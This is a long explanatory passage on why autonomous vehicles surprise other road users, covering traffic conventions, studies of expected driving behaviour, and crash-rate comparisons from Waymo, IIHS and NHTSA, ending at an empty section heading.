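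Game theorists call a stable outcome of this kind a Nash equilibrium. Nothing in the table favours one equilibrium over the other, so the drivers need a convention to choose between them. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, follow the philosopher David Lewis in treating a convention as one of several possible equilibria in a game where people need to coordinate.

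Without a convention for who goes first, both sides would do badly. In the third equilibrium, each side chooses at random and goes 2 times in 13. Both then wait about 72% of the time and both go about 2% of the time. Each side's average payoff is about 0.15, compared with 1.5 under a convention that lets each go first half the time.

Having a convention doesn't help if the other driver has a different one. Here are two sensible conventions for the stop:

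- **Line first:** whoever reaches the line first goes first.
- **Halt first:** whoever comes to a complete halt first goes first.

The other driver reaches the line slightly before the AV but is still creeping forward when the AV stops. Two rules could decide who goes first, and either works if both follow it. She goes first under "line first", and the AV goes first under "halt first".

Now let the AV follow "halt first" while she follows "line first". The AV halted first, so by its convention it goes. She reached the line first, so by hers she goes. They meet in the middle. Swap the conventions and each concludes that it is the other's turn, so both wait. Neither has been careless or misjudged what happened, and each would have got through smoothly with a partner who shared its convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich call conventions incompatible when a mixture of them is no longer an equilibrium.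 (Their own simulated drivers, trained in separate groups, settled on the left side of the road in some groups and the right in others, and did worse when mixed.)

Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction who has filmed self-driving cars in the United States, describes a similar pattern at real junctions in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026). The cars halt at a four-way stop and take a long time to decide when to go. They sometimes start at the same moment as another car, so they stop again. Human drivers usually avoid this by watching for another car to move or slow slightly and responding at once. When a car responds late, the other driver has already stopped waiting for its response.

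Pedestrians can be surprised in the same way. In a video that Brown and his colleagues analysed, a family of four was standing at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. The adults waved an approaching self-driving car on, but it stopped beside them for 11 seconds. They took this as an invitation to cross and stepped out just as the car started moving, then had to jump back. Someone in the back seat shouted an apology through the window.

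That example comes from 18 hours of footage that enthusiasts posted on YouTube, according to the University of Copenhagen. The researchers studied how encounters went wrong, but a collection like this can't show how often they do. Brown worked on both projects, so the two accounts aren't independent. Still, the account of hesitation followed by a simultaneous start fits the standoffs with Google's cars in 2009 and 2015.

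Engineers have to pick some convention. *Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (2025) describes a planner that gives lower priority to cars farther from the stop line, which is close to "line first". Other planners estimate each driver's type. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes one that predicts whether each driver is aggressive before negotiating the junction. This approach is more flexible, but an aggressive driver and a polite one who follows a different convention can look much the same for the first second or two.

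An engineer can look for a clash of conventions by searching the logs for a pause followed by two nearly simultaneous starts. She can then replay the encounter in simulation with a second copy of the AV in place of the human driver. If the two copies take turns without trouble but the AV still gets stuck when it meets human drivers, the cause is probably that the AV and the drivers follow different conventions.

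### Written rules that differ from local practice

At the all-way stop, either convention would have worked if both drivers had followed it. In other places, the law requires one convention but local drivers follow another.

Rolling stops like those filmed in Connecticut are one example. Other practices that contradict the law are well-established local conventions, such as one that Pittsburgh is known for. When the light turns green there, drivers going straight often let the first oncoming car turn left in front of them, although the law gives priority to traffic going straight. An AV that pulls away promptly on green is right, but it will surprise an oncoming driver who has started her left turn expecting it to wait. The AV's prediction will also be wrong if it was based on her obeying the law.

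People surprised in this way often admit that the car was in the right, saying something like "yes, that's the rule, but nobody does it". This distinguishes them from passengers surprised by a difference in models, who think the car drove badly. If the same manoeuvre by the same software draws complaints in one city but not in another, the cause is probably local practice. The engineer will find in the logs either a legal rule that excluded the trajectory people expected or a heavy penalty for breaking such a rule.

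A company therefore can't fix the problem once for its whole fleet. If a car had learned to allow for Pittsburgh's left turns, drivers in a city without that custom would wonder why it wasn't moving.

### People who override the rules

A police officer at a junction can wave traffic through a red light or hold it at a green one. Road workers with stop signs on poles do much the same. While they are there, the correct decision depends on their directions.

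An AV that stays at a red light while an officer waves it forward is usually wrong, because the officer's direction takes priority over the light. But an AV that correctly obeys the officer and crosses on red will startle a driver on the cross street who hasn't noticed the officer. An AV may also be right to ignore a signal from someone who has no authority, such as a shopkeeper who steps into the road to wave a delivery van out, even though the shopkeeper expects the AV to stop.

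When someone in the road gestures, the software has to decide whether she is directing traffic or only standing in it, and whether she has the authority to direct it. It also has to work out what the gesture means, whether it is meant for this car or the one in the next lane, and how long it applies. People judge how long a gesture applies without thinking, but Waymo had to recall its cars partly because of this problem, after one lost sight of an officer for a moment.

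When the software isn't sure, it may stop and wait, which can be a poor choice around an emergency. Researchers who studied video of self-driving cars wrote in The Conversation that the cars tend to stop in the middle of the road as soon as they perceive a problem. Some of these incidents involved nearby emergency vehicles. Hannah Pelikan, who studies human–robot interaction and works with Brown, says in the Stockholm University article that human interaction has no "time-out mode". If a car stays stopped after an officer has waved at it twice, the officer has to leave the other traffic to deal with it.

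An engineer can check for this cause by deleting the officer from the recorded scene and running the planner again. If the car makes the same decision without her, her signal had no influence on it. If it originally crossed on red and now stops, it was following her signal, and the drivers who were surprised probably hadn't seen her.

### What better sensing would and wouldn't fix

Better sensing would remove the surprises that come from a car having too little information. For example, a car that could see through fog wouldn't stop for it. Better sensing would also help a car respond to officers, since it has to see a hand signal clearly before it can interpret it. But a sharper image wouldn't show whether the person signaling has any authority, or whether the order still applies once a truck has blocked the view.

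Better sensing wouldn't resolve a clash of conventions. In the all-way-stop example, both drivers can see each other, and the table still has two stable outcomes. A car that detected the other's first few centimetres of movement could back down sooner when both start at once, which would make the encounter less dangerous, but it would still need a convention to determine whose turn it was. Sensing also makes no difference where written rules differ from local practice, since a car with a perfect view of an empty junction must still stop at the line.

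Some surprises would become more common as AVs get better at sensing and steering. The sharp lane change alarmed the passenger because the car could do both better than she could. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a robot and a human who start with the same model can end up with different ones as the robot's more advanced sensors collect information that the human doesn't have. An AV with a better view around parked cars will brake more often for children whom the driver behind can't see, and that driver will more often have reason to wonder why it stopped.

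## Finding out what people expect

The costs in the passenger's model of the lane change were invented. A team that wants its planner to account for real people's expectations has to get such figures by asking people or watching what they do. Questionnaires are a sensible start because they are cheap and reach many people. Later methods tend to involve fewer people but get closer to what happens on the road.

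### Preferred driving style

Researchers at Florida Atlantic University asked 352 people the same questions about their own driving and about a self-driving car. Most wanted the car to drive like a less aggressive version of themselves, according to Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021). Asking about both helps because people use words differently. Two drivers may disagree about whether a two-second gap is large, but each can say whether the car should leave more room than she does.

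The survey depends on people knowing how they drive, and many don't. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), Basu, Yang and colleagues had 15 students drive a simulator through 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway. In a second session, the students rode as passengers through six of the tasks in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers didn't tell them that their own driving was included, and changed the scenery so they wouldn't recognise it. The students rated each style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

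In one simulator study, students tended to prefer a driving style more defensive than their own. The style they liked best correlated strongly with the one they thought was theirs, which had little to do with how they actually drove. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) found something similar in another simulator. Most participants preferred a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic. They also misclassified their own style and gave it mediocre ratings.

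So people want a car that drives more calmly than they do, whether they are asked in a survey or experience the driving. The people surveyed wanted a car calmer than how they described their own driving, while the students wanted one that drove the way they thought they drove. A company that recorded a customer's driving and copied it would probably give her a car more aggressive than she wants.

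Fifteen students is a small sample, and watching a classroom projection screen can't make them feel a hard stop. Driving-style studies also measure what passengers like, which is closer to a normative expectation than a predictive one. None of these studies put participants in the car behind.

### Ratings of trajectories

A planner has to choose between particular trajectories in a particular scene, so "less aggressive" is of little use to it. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) therefore asked people to make the same kind of choice. The team, mostly from the AV company Motional, simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenarios. They showed 65 online annotators pairs of videos of the same scenario and asked which showed the more reasonable driving. The annotators made 40,560 judgments on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

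Some of the answers would help an engineer decide how much room to leave pedestrians. In one pair of drives, all 14 annotators preferred the car that stayed in its lane over the one that changed lanes to keep farther from a pedestrian who wasn't on the road. In another, 33 of 34 preferred a car that passed slowly and close to a pedestrian in the road over one that left more room but went much faster.

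The annotators were divided on many other pairs. Helou and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the difference between the two vote counts by the total number of votes. If agreement is *a*, the majority's share of the vote is (1 + *a*)/2, so an agreement of 0.2 means a 60–40 split. The table gives the number of pairs at each level of agreement and the accuracy of the team's best model, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees).

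| Majority's share of the vote | Pairs | Random forest's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 60.9% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 65.2% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 75.7% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 82.7% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 93.3% |

When annotators split 60–40 on a pair, a system that picks the majority's choice still disagrees with 40% of them. Based on the midpoint of each band in the table, a system that always sided with the majority would match a randomly chosen judgment roughly 83% of the time. No system could do better without knowing who was judging. Helou and colleagues found a similar rate for people, with the median annotator agreeing with the group's preference 84.1% of the time.

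A system scored against the group's preference, as the random forest was, could in principle reach 100%. But on close pairs the group's preference is partly luck. Suppose 55% of all drivers would prefer drive A. A sample of 24 would favour drive B about 24% of the time and tie about 14% of the time. A system that had learned the public's true preference would then lose marks for it. (Helou and colleagues got their labels from a statistical model that pools comparisons, which may steady them a little.)

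Disagreement among annotators doesn't explain all the errors, though. The random forest scored 82.3% overall, and roughly one in six of its errors fell on pairs where at least 90% of the annotators agreed. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) tested a ranked set of driving rules on the same data and attributed much of the rules' mismatch of about 20% to variation in human judgment. That explanation is reasonable for pairs that split the annotators, but not for those where nearly all of them agreed.

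*DriveJudge* (2026), a dataset for evaluating driving, leaves out pairs of trajectories without a clear preference because forcing people to choose adds noise. In its example, both trajectories are safe and differ only in that one car creeps forward while the other stays put. Removing such pairs makes it easier to tell a good model from a bad one. But near ties are also useful to a planner, since either choice is acceptable. Creeping forward can also matter, as Google's engineers found at four-way stops, though someone watching a video may care about it less than someone waiting at the stop line.

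The *DriveJudge* annotators also wrote comments, including one that it was reasonable for a car to cross a double yellow line because of a stopped truck, and another that it was unreasonable to stay in the opposite lane too long. Waymo's assertive style would be acceptable under the first comment, but under the second it would depend on how long the car took to return to its lane.

### Waymo's marks out of ten

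*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents Waymo's dataset for end-to-end driving, in which one neural network turns camera images into a trajectory. The dataset has 4,021 clips of situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving, such as a flock of birds in the road. For each clip to be marked, trained raters find the moment when the car has to make a decision. They then choose three possible trajectories for the next five seconds, at least one of them good, and mark each out of ten.

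A trajectory starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters may take off more if several faults occur together.

A system under test proposes a trajectory of its own. If this stays close enough to one of the three, it earns the same mark. Beyond that limit, the score falls quickly:

score = mark × 0.1^(excess ÷ limit)

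The excess is the distance beyond the limit. For a car doing 25 mph or more, the sideways limit three seconds ahead is 1 metre, so a trajectory 1.3 metres to the side of one marked 10 scores about 5. The system keeps the highest score from its three comparisons. A second calculation uses wider limits at five seconds, and the final score is the average of the two results, but never less than 4.

A system that always matched the raters' favourite would still score below 10, because it can't earn more than the favourite, which got 8 in one scene with a cable car at a busy junction. The highest score among the systems that Xu and colleagues describe is 7.986, and a year later *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) still lists 7.84 among the ten best published scores. Readers can't tell from the scores alone how much of the gap below 10 comes from poor driving and how much from strict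 marking.

Copying human drivers doesn't reliably earn high marks from the raters. Xu and colleagues compared 19 systems and found only a mild correlation between a system's marks and how closely it followed the path the car had actually taken. One system was among the closest to that path but scored well below most of the others.

The marking scheme also reflects what is correct more than what people expect. A slow roll through an empty stop sign loses 2 points for legality and scores 8. A car that stops and then waits for no reason loses 1 for inefficiency and scores 9, even though the driver behind is more likely to expect the roll. Raters can also move forward through the recording to see what other road users did next, while the driver behind has to guess.

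Another problem with both datasets is that the other cars don't respond to the trajectory being judged, so a trajectory that would have confused another driver can look fine. In the Reasonable Crowd videos, the other cars follow fixed paths, and there are no stop signs, traffic lights or bicycles.

### Interviews

A questionnaire or a pair of videos can only test situations that the researchers thought of. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American owners of cars with driver assistance. In interviews of 45 to 90 minutes, the owners described what had surprised them and how they explained it. The researchers then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

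They were looking for "folk theories", the informal explanations people build from experience. One owner thought the car stopped on busy streets because it sensed too many things at once. Another had concluded that it would avoid only things that looked like traffic cones. These theories may be wrong about the software, but they affect what the owner does next. Somebody who believes the car avoids only cones will presumably take the wheel when he sees a box in the road.

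Owners found phantom braking, in which a car slows suddenly for no visible reason, harder to explain. One guessed that an optical illusion in the front camera caused it, but admitted that he hadn't worked it out. The Bayesian account describes this kind of surprise. A team that only asked him to rate the braking would learn only that he disliked it, which is easy to predict.

Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Twelve of the owners drove Teslas, 13 were men, and some were recruited through social media or at charging stations, where enthusiasts are easy to find. More importantly, all were responsible for watching the road, and many had chosen how aggressively the car drove, so a passenger in a driverless taxi may form quite different theories.

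### Video of real encounters

People also misremember what happened, or didn't know what they expected until the car did something else. Video avoids this problem by recording what people do. For example, when the family stepped off the kerb in front of a self-driving car, their action showed that they expected it to stay where it was.

That clip comes from *The Halting Problem*, a study by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen. According to the University of Copenhagen, they took their footage from 70 YouTube videos and analysed individual sequences in depth instead of surveying the material broadly. Brown's colleague Hannah Pelikan collects her own footage. Stockholm University says she rides self-driving shuttle buses over long periods and films them from several angles. She and her colleagues then look for moments when an encounter goes wrong and annotate what each party did.

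Brown (2024) writes in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* that road users communicate through small movements, which they combine to make and accept offers, make requests and show urgency. A driver who slows to leave a gap is offering it, and Pelikan thinks an automated vehicle should accelerate promptly to accept. An engineer can look for this sequence in a fleet's recordings and measure how long the car took to respond.

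The researchers still have to infer what people were thinking. A pedestrian may step back because the car surprised her or because she remembered she had left her keys behind. YouTube videos are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to post a car getting stuck than one crossing a junction uneventfully. A camera in the back seat doesn't show what the driver behind could see. A company with cameras on all sides of its cars and recordings of uneventful trips could do much better.

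### Simulated encounters

No two encounters on the road are the same, so it is hard to tell which part of an AV's behaviour made a person brake. A simulator can repeat the encounter and change only the AV's behaviour. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 50 licensed drivers from New York wore virtual-reality headsets and met an AV at a four-way junction with yield signs. The AV matched each driver's speed on the approach so that both arrived at about the same time.

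One version of the AV always yielded and another never did. A third used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers to decide when to go. The trial counts add up as follows:

| AV's behaviour | Person went first | AV went first |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 151 | 48 |
| Imitates human drivers | 116 | 84 |
| Never yields | 10 | 185 |

Even when the AV always yielded, it went first in 24% of the encounters, so waiting for people evidently doesn't guarantee that they will go. Having the right of way didn't guarantee it either. When the AV never yielded, it went first in 70 of the 74 encounters in which the person had the right of way.

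The researchers also fitted an equation that predicts how hard a driver will press the accelerator or brake. Its inputs are the positions of both vehicles over three seconds, and it allows half a second for the driver to react:

pedal = (weights × driver's positions) + (weights × AV's positions) + constant

With the weights fixed, they could move the AV around in the model and see where a driver would brake for it. In one left-turn scenario where the AV crossed first, drivers braked near the AVs that yielded or imitated people. They accelerated near the AV that never yielded, apparently because they expected it to be out of the way soon. When neither side had a clear right of way and the yielding AV ended up going first, drivers started to go, braked and waited, then started again, much as they do in standoffs on real streets.

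These results reflect predictive expectations better than any rating does, because drivers who guess wrong have to brake. But drivers may also brake out of caution, whatever they expect. The participants were 27.5 years old on average, and they were in no danger. The experiment shows how people respond when cars arrive at a junction at exactly the same time, which seldom happens on real roads.

Ratings and behaviour are more informative together. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator study of driver assistance at Delft University of Technology. After each run, 24 drivers rated whether the car had understood their intentions. The harder they had steered against the car, the lower their ratings tended to be. Steering force might therefore reveal a mismatch between the driver's intentions and the car's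 actions as it happens, without a questionnaire. But the researchers had set the car to steer towards a motorcyclist in every automated run, so some drivers' resistance was an attempt to prevent a crash. Driverless taxis would need another signal because their passengers don't steer.

### Different standards for machines and people

In the Florida survey, people wanted an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they said they drove. This suggests that they hold machines to a stricter standard, but the difference could also arise because they were comparing being a passenger with being the driver. Many people who brake late would like a friend who is driving them to brake earlier, even though they don't hold friends to a special standard.

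The experiment by Basu and colleagues suggests that people hold autonomous cars to the same standard as themselves. The students wanted the car to drive the way they believed they drove, although they thought they drove better than they did.

Some owners in the folk-theories study also wanted the car to share people's bad habits. One liked Tesla's aggressive setting because it seemed "more like a human", pointing out that people roll through stop signs all the time. Several of the specialists in the double-yellow-line case also wanted the AV to bend a rule. On snow, another owner trusted the system less than a human driver because phantom braking could make the car skid. His complaint was about competence, and he would presumably have objected to a human driver who braked at random too.

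Surveys of preferred driving style can't separate the effect of being told that a computer is driving from the experience of being a passenger. A cleaner test would show two groups the same video and tell one that a person was driving and the other that a computer was. If the second group judged the driving more harshly, the label would be the only possible reason. Current evidence supports the claim that people prefer calm driving when they are passengers. There is much weaker evidence on whether they judge the same manoeuvre differently when a machine performs it.

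### Differences by place and over time

A Californian owner told Perry and Ammari that she kept her Tesla at its shortest following distance because other drivers would otherwise keep cutting in front of her. She said everyone in her area did the same. Tesla had blamed an accident on a driver's use of that setting. Drivers where she lives merge into gaps that would seem cautious on a quiet road, so an AV that left such a gap would often have to brake.

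Road layouts differ too. Brown points out that American cities have many four-way junctions, while Europe more often has roundabouts. Data on turn-taking in San Francisco may therefore be of limited use in Stockholm.

But place doesn't explain every difference in what people expect. The Californian's problem may come from heavy traffic, in which case drivers in any crowded city would recognise it. Expectations also vary with the situation within a single city. In one scenario Chang and colleagues examined, several pedestrians came very close to the car, and most annotators wanted it to hold its course instead of swerving to give them more room. And people who have driven on the same continent often disagree. Every annotator in the Reasonable Crowd study reported more than 20,000 miles of driving in North America, yet they split almost evenly on 180 pairs of videos.

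We can't tell from existing data how much people's expectations vary from place to place. The Reasonable Crowd annotators all had North American experience, and Waymo hides the names of the cities in its dataset for confidentiality. Showing the same videos to drivers in several cities would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

There is some evidence that expectations change with exposure. One owner began cautiously because he didn't trust his car, then made it drive more aggressively as he got used to it. Familiarity didn't reassure another owner, who said he had to be ready to grab the wheel at every moment and found it exhausting. The Californian used some features less after reading about the accident that Tesla blamed on a driver's settings, although nothing had happened to her own car.

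All of these people were describing changes from memory, and their cars were changing too. A Tesla update can change how a car drives from one day to the next, so an owner who is less surprised than he was a year ago may have adapted to the car, or the car may have improved. To find out which, a company could show regular riders the same recorded clips every few months and ask what they think the car will do next. It would also have to find the people who took one ride, disliked it and never came back.

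## What crash records show about surprised drivers

A driver who can't tell why the AV ahead has stopped may run into it. A common claim is that this happens often, because AVs brake when no human would and the drivers behind expect them to keep going.

The claim relies on crash reports that companies testing AVs in California must file. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, found that in 73% of the crashes in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the AV from behind. In a poster, Goodall compares this with a national figure of 33% for rear-end crashes of every kind. Other studies, some with very little data, found a similar pattern. Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, review several, including one of only 26 crashes in which rear-end crashes were the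 most common type.

All of these figures are shares. Calculating how often anyone runs into an AV also requires the distance the AVs drove. Goodall then compared rates for this type of crash, which he said nobody had done before.

### A large share and a low rate

Waymo publishes crash figures for its driverless cars, and at the end of November 2026 the latest ran to June. They cover 271.3 million miles. For each type of crash, Waymo compares its own count with the number it would expect if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. These are the crashes in which somebody was hurt:

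| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Change | Share of human total | Share of Waymo's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% | 17% | 53% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% | 41% | 9% |
| All other types listed | 416 | 64 | −85% | 42% | 38% |
| **Total** | 989 | 167 | −83% | 100% | 100% |

Front-to-rear crashes fell by nearly half, but their share of the total tripled because other types fell much further. Their old share was 17.1%. Since 52% of these crashes remain but only 16.9% of all crashes do, their new share is 17.1% × 0.52 ÷ 0.169, or about 53%. If Waymo had prevented all other types of crash, the share would be 100%, and a reader who saw only that number might think its cars had a serious braking problem.

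Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures, but it takes its crashes from reports it must file with NHTSA, and it lets anyone download the list. The number expected of human drivers is less certain, because Waymo raises it to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. If that adjustment is the same for every type of crash, removing it would lower the expected number of front-to-rear crashes to about 115, and Waymo's 88 would be only 23% lower. Front-to-rear crashes in which an airbag went off need no such adjustment, and they support the larger reduction. Waymo had 34 of them against an expected 57, or 41% fewer.

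"Front-to-rear" also covers both crashes where a Waymo hits the vehicle ahead and crashes where another vehicle hits a Waymo from behind. The claim about surprised drivers concerns only the second kind.

### The Insurance Institute's comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, separated the two in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started from the crash reports that AV companies sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Until 2025 the companies had to report almost any contact, and one report was of a car that scraped its underside turning into a parking lot. Human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so the raw crash counts for AVs and human drivers can't be compared.

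The researchers cut 1,692 records down to 977 separate incidents. They then dropped about a quarter because the software wasn't driving, the car wasn't on a public road or they didn't consider the event a crash. For each of the remaining 736, they read the written account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car hadn't carried expensive sensors or a well-known company's name. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they didn't. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents.

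Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so the rates come from its 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, and both sets of figures leave out freeways. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate. The next table shows front-to-rear crashes between two vehicles. Its expected numbers are the human rate multiplied by Waymo's miles.

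| Two-vehicle front-to-rear crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference in rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo ran into the other vehicle | 22 | 2 | −91% | −98% to −63% |
| The other vehicle ran into the Waymo | 22 | 13 | −40% | −65% to +3% |

The two expected numbers are equal because every such crash between human drivers has one vehicle in front and one behind. In Waymo's 15 crashes, the Waymo was in front 13 times, mainly because Waymos rarely hit other vehicles, rather than because their driving leads people to hit them.

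These results count against the claim in its strong form. Other drivers rear-ended Waymos less often per mile than they rear-ended one another, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. The finding applies to one company, on surface streets, up to the end of 2024. For crashes of all types, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where the human figures also cover Oakland and other places that Waymo didn't serve.

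The filter that makes the comparison fair may also remove many of the crashes the claim is about. A driver who creeps forward because she expects the AV to go will usually hit it at walking pace, and neither she nor the company would normally call the police. Teoh and colleagues judged only 14% of the crashes with a stationary AV worth reporting. Waymo says that each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph in 41% of its reported collisions, and that nobody can yet estimate a comparable figure for human drivers with much certainty. Current data wouldn't show whether AVs are hit this lightly more often than human drivers are.

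### Why this type of crash fell least

A car can't do much about the driver behind it, so even a perfect AV would probably prevent a larger share of the crashes it might cause than of the crashes in which other drivers run into it. Even if AVs have a lower crash rate than human drivers, surprise could still cause some of the remaining crashes. For example, a 40% fall might have been 60% if the cars had braked more predictably.

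Suppose an AV and the car behind are travelling at the same speed, and the AV brakes to a halt. The car behind will hit it if:

reaction time > time gap − (speed ÷ 2) × (1 ÷ follower's braking − 1 ÷ AV's braking)

When both vehicles brake equally hard, the last term is zero and the driver behind only has to react within the time gap between them. At 13 metres a second (about 30 mph), with the AV braking at 8 metres per second squared and the driver behind at 6, the last term is about 0.27 seconds, so a driver following 1.5 seconds behind has 1.23 seconds to react.

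The usual causes affect different parts of this formula. Tailgating shortens the time gap, while looking at a phone lengthens the reaction time. An AV that brakes hard makes the last term larger, and one that brakes unexpectedly may also lengthen the reaction time if the driver behind needs a moment to believe what she sees.

That last effect may be small for a driver who is watching the road. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016) examined how drivers of cars, trucks and buses braked when they were closing on a vehicle ahead. How hard they braked depended strongly on how fast that vehicle grew in their view, and they typically started braking less than a second after the growth reached a certain level. Earlier estimates had put the delay at 1.5 seconds or more after an unexpected event such as brake lights coming on. Drivers seem to respond mostly to the closing distance, regardless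 of what they expected.

Driver inattention is common in rear-end crashes that don't involve AVs. NHTSA required automatic emergency braking in new passenger vehicles to address crashes in which the driver doesn't brake or brakes too weakly.

The most direct evidence on braking comes from a paper by NHTSA staff, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), which sorted the crashes that AV companies reported up to June 2025. The AV was the vehicle in front in 97% of the 446 rear-end crashes. Where it had no safety driver on board, it was already stationary in 78% of the cases, moving at a steady but lower speed in 13% and slowing down in only 9%. If sudden braking were the main cause, a larger share should have been slowing down.

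"Stationary", though, covers both a car that has waited at a red light for 20 seconds and one that stopped abruptly a second before the impact. The analysts recorded why the AVs had stopped or slowed, and their categories include red lights, stop signs, traffic jams and giving way, all of which a driver behind would usually understand. Wiacek gives no matching breakdown for human-driven cars. Among the AVs that were hit, 17% of those with a safety driver were slowing down, nearly twice the share of driverless ones. The driverless cars' newer software may brake less abruptly, or the two groups may simply have driven in different places.

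An older set of crashes looks similar. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classified 322 California crashes from 2018 to January 2024 that happened while the software was driving. In 105, a vehicle hit a stationary one ahead, and in 35 it hit one that was slowing down. The stationary AVs had typically stopped at a signal or stop sign, or were giving way before a turn or while joining a road from a ramp.

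An AV that stops before a right turn may surprise the driver behind in a way that the common claim overlooks. As at the empty stop line, she may assume that the AV has gone and move off while looking left. She is surprised that it didn't go, not that it braked, and the crash would appear in Wiacek's figures as a collision with a stationary car. Human drivers who hesitate also get hit this way, and neither study shows whether AVs hesitate more.

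Waymo's cars may also spend more time standing still. They pick up and drop off passengers all day, mostly in busy parts of cities, and a stationary car can be hit even though it adds no miles. If Waymos stopped twice as often per mile as other cars, a rate 40% lower per mile would be 70% lower per stop. (The factor of two is invented.) Waymo's own comparison adjusts for which parts of a city its cars drive in, but not for the time of day or the number of stops.

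Long stops might also lead to sideswipes, since an impatient driver who pulls out to pass may clip the AV's side. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, reports that when other vehicles sideswiped driverless cars going the same way, 43% of the driverless cars had stopped and another 24% were picking up passengers. But both of the reports she quotes describe a passenger opening a door into a passing car. Waymo also had 12 sideways injury crashes against an expected 68, so failed overtakes don't seem to be common.

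Waymo could probably separate these explanations with recordings it already has, because its cars also have sensors facing backwards. For each crash, it would need to measure:

- how closely the other vehicle had been following before the AV slowed down
- when the other driver started to brake, if she did
- how hard the AV braked, and how long it had been stationary
- whether the reason for the stop was visible from behind

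If the driver behind was already following closely long before the AV slowed, that would point to tailgating. A driver who didn't brake before hitting a car that had been stopped for a long time was probably not looking. The best evidence for surprise would be a driver who followed at a normal distance and hit an AV that had just braked for something she couldn't see. The same measurements for thousands of stops without a crash would be just as important. If a third of crashes involve a tailgater but so do a third of all stops, there is no sign that tailgating makes a crash more likely. To test whether time spent stopped matters, researchers would also need the number of crashes per stop for human drivers at the same junctions.

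Waymo's move to more assertive driving in 2025 allows a rougher test. If hesitation had been causing crashes, other drivers should have run into Waymo's cars at a lower rate after the change. The IIHS data end before the change, and Waymo's published totals combine the years before and after it, so neither shows whether the rate fell. A comparison would also have to account for the new cities and new cars that Waymo added in the same period.

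### Braking for no visible reason

Owners of cars with driver assistance have long experienced unexpected braking. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into "phantom braking" in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) lists 354 complaints in nine months. Owners said their cars braked without warning at highway speed while driver assistance was on, often several times in one drive.

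NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. By then owners had made about 25,900 reports to NHTSA or Tesla, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) identifies no collisions among them. Typically, the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds with nothing ahead in its lane, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Many owners mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Some of Tesla's data was consistent with a link to its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

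The distances help explain why so much unexpected braking led to no known crashes. A car that loses 15 mph in two seconds is slowing at about 3.4 metres per second squared, which is firm braking but not an emergency stop. A driver behind who didn't react during those two seconds would get about 7 metres closer. At 65 mph, someone following two seconds behind has a gap of 58 metres, while a tailgater half a second behind has less than 15 metres and would lose nearly half of it.

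This is fairly good evidence that surprise seldom causes a crash by itself. It applies only partly to driverless taxis, which have no driver to press the accelerator and may brake to a complete stop on a street where cars follow closely. The reports also came from the people in the Teslas, and a driver who had to brake hard behind one would be unlikely to file a complaint about someone else's car.

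Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla released software in February and March 2022 to reduce the braking, which may explain much of the drop. But complaints had also tended to arrive when the problem was in the news, so some of the drop may be due to less coverage. NHTSA notes that closing the case does not mean it found the cars to have no safety defect.

### What crash counts miss

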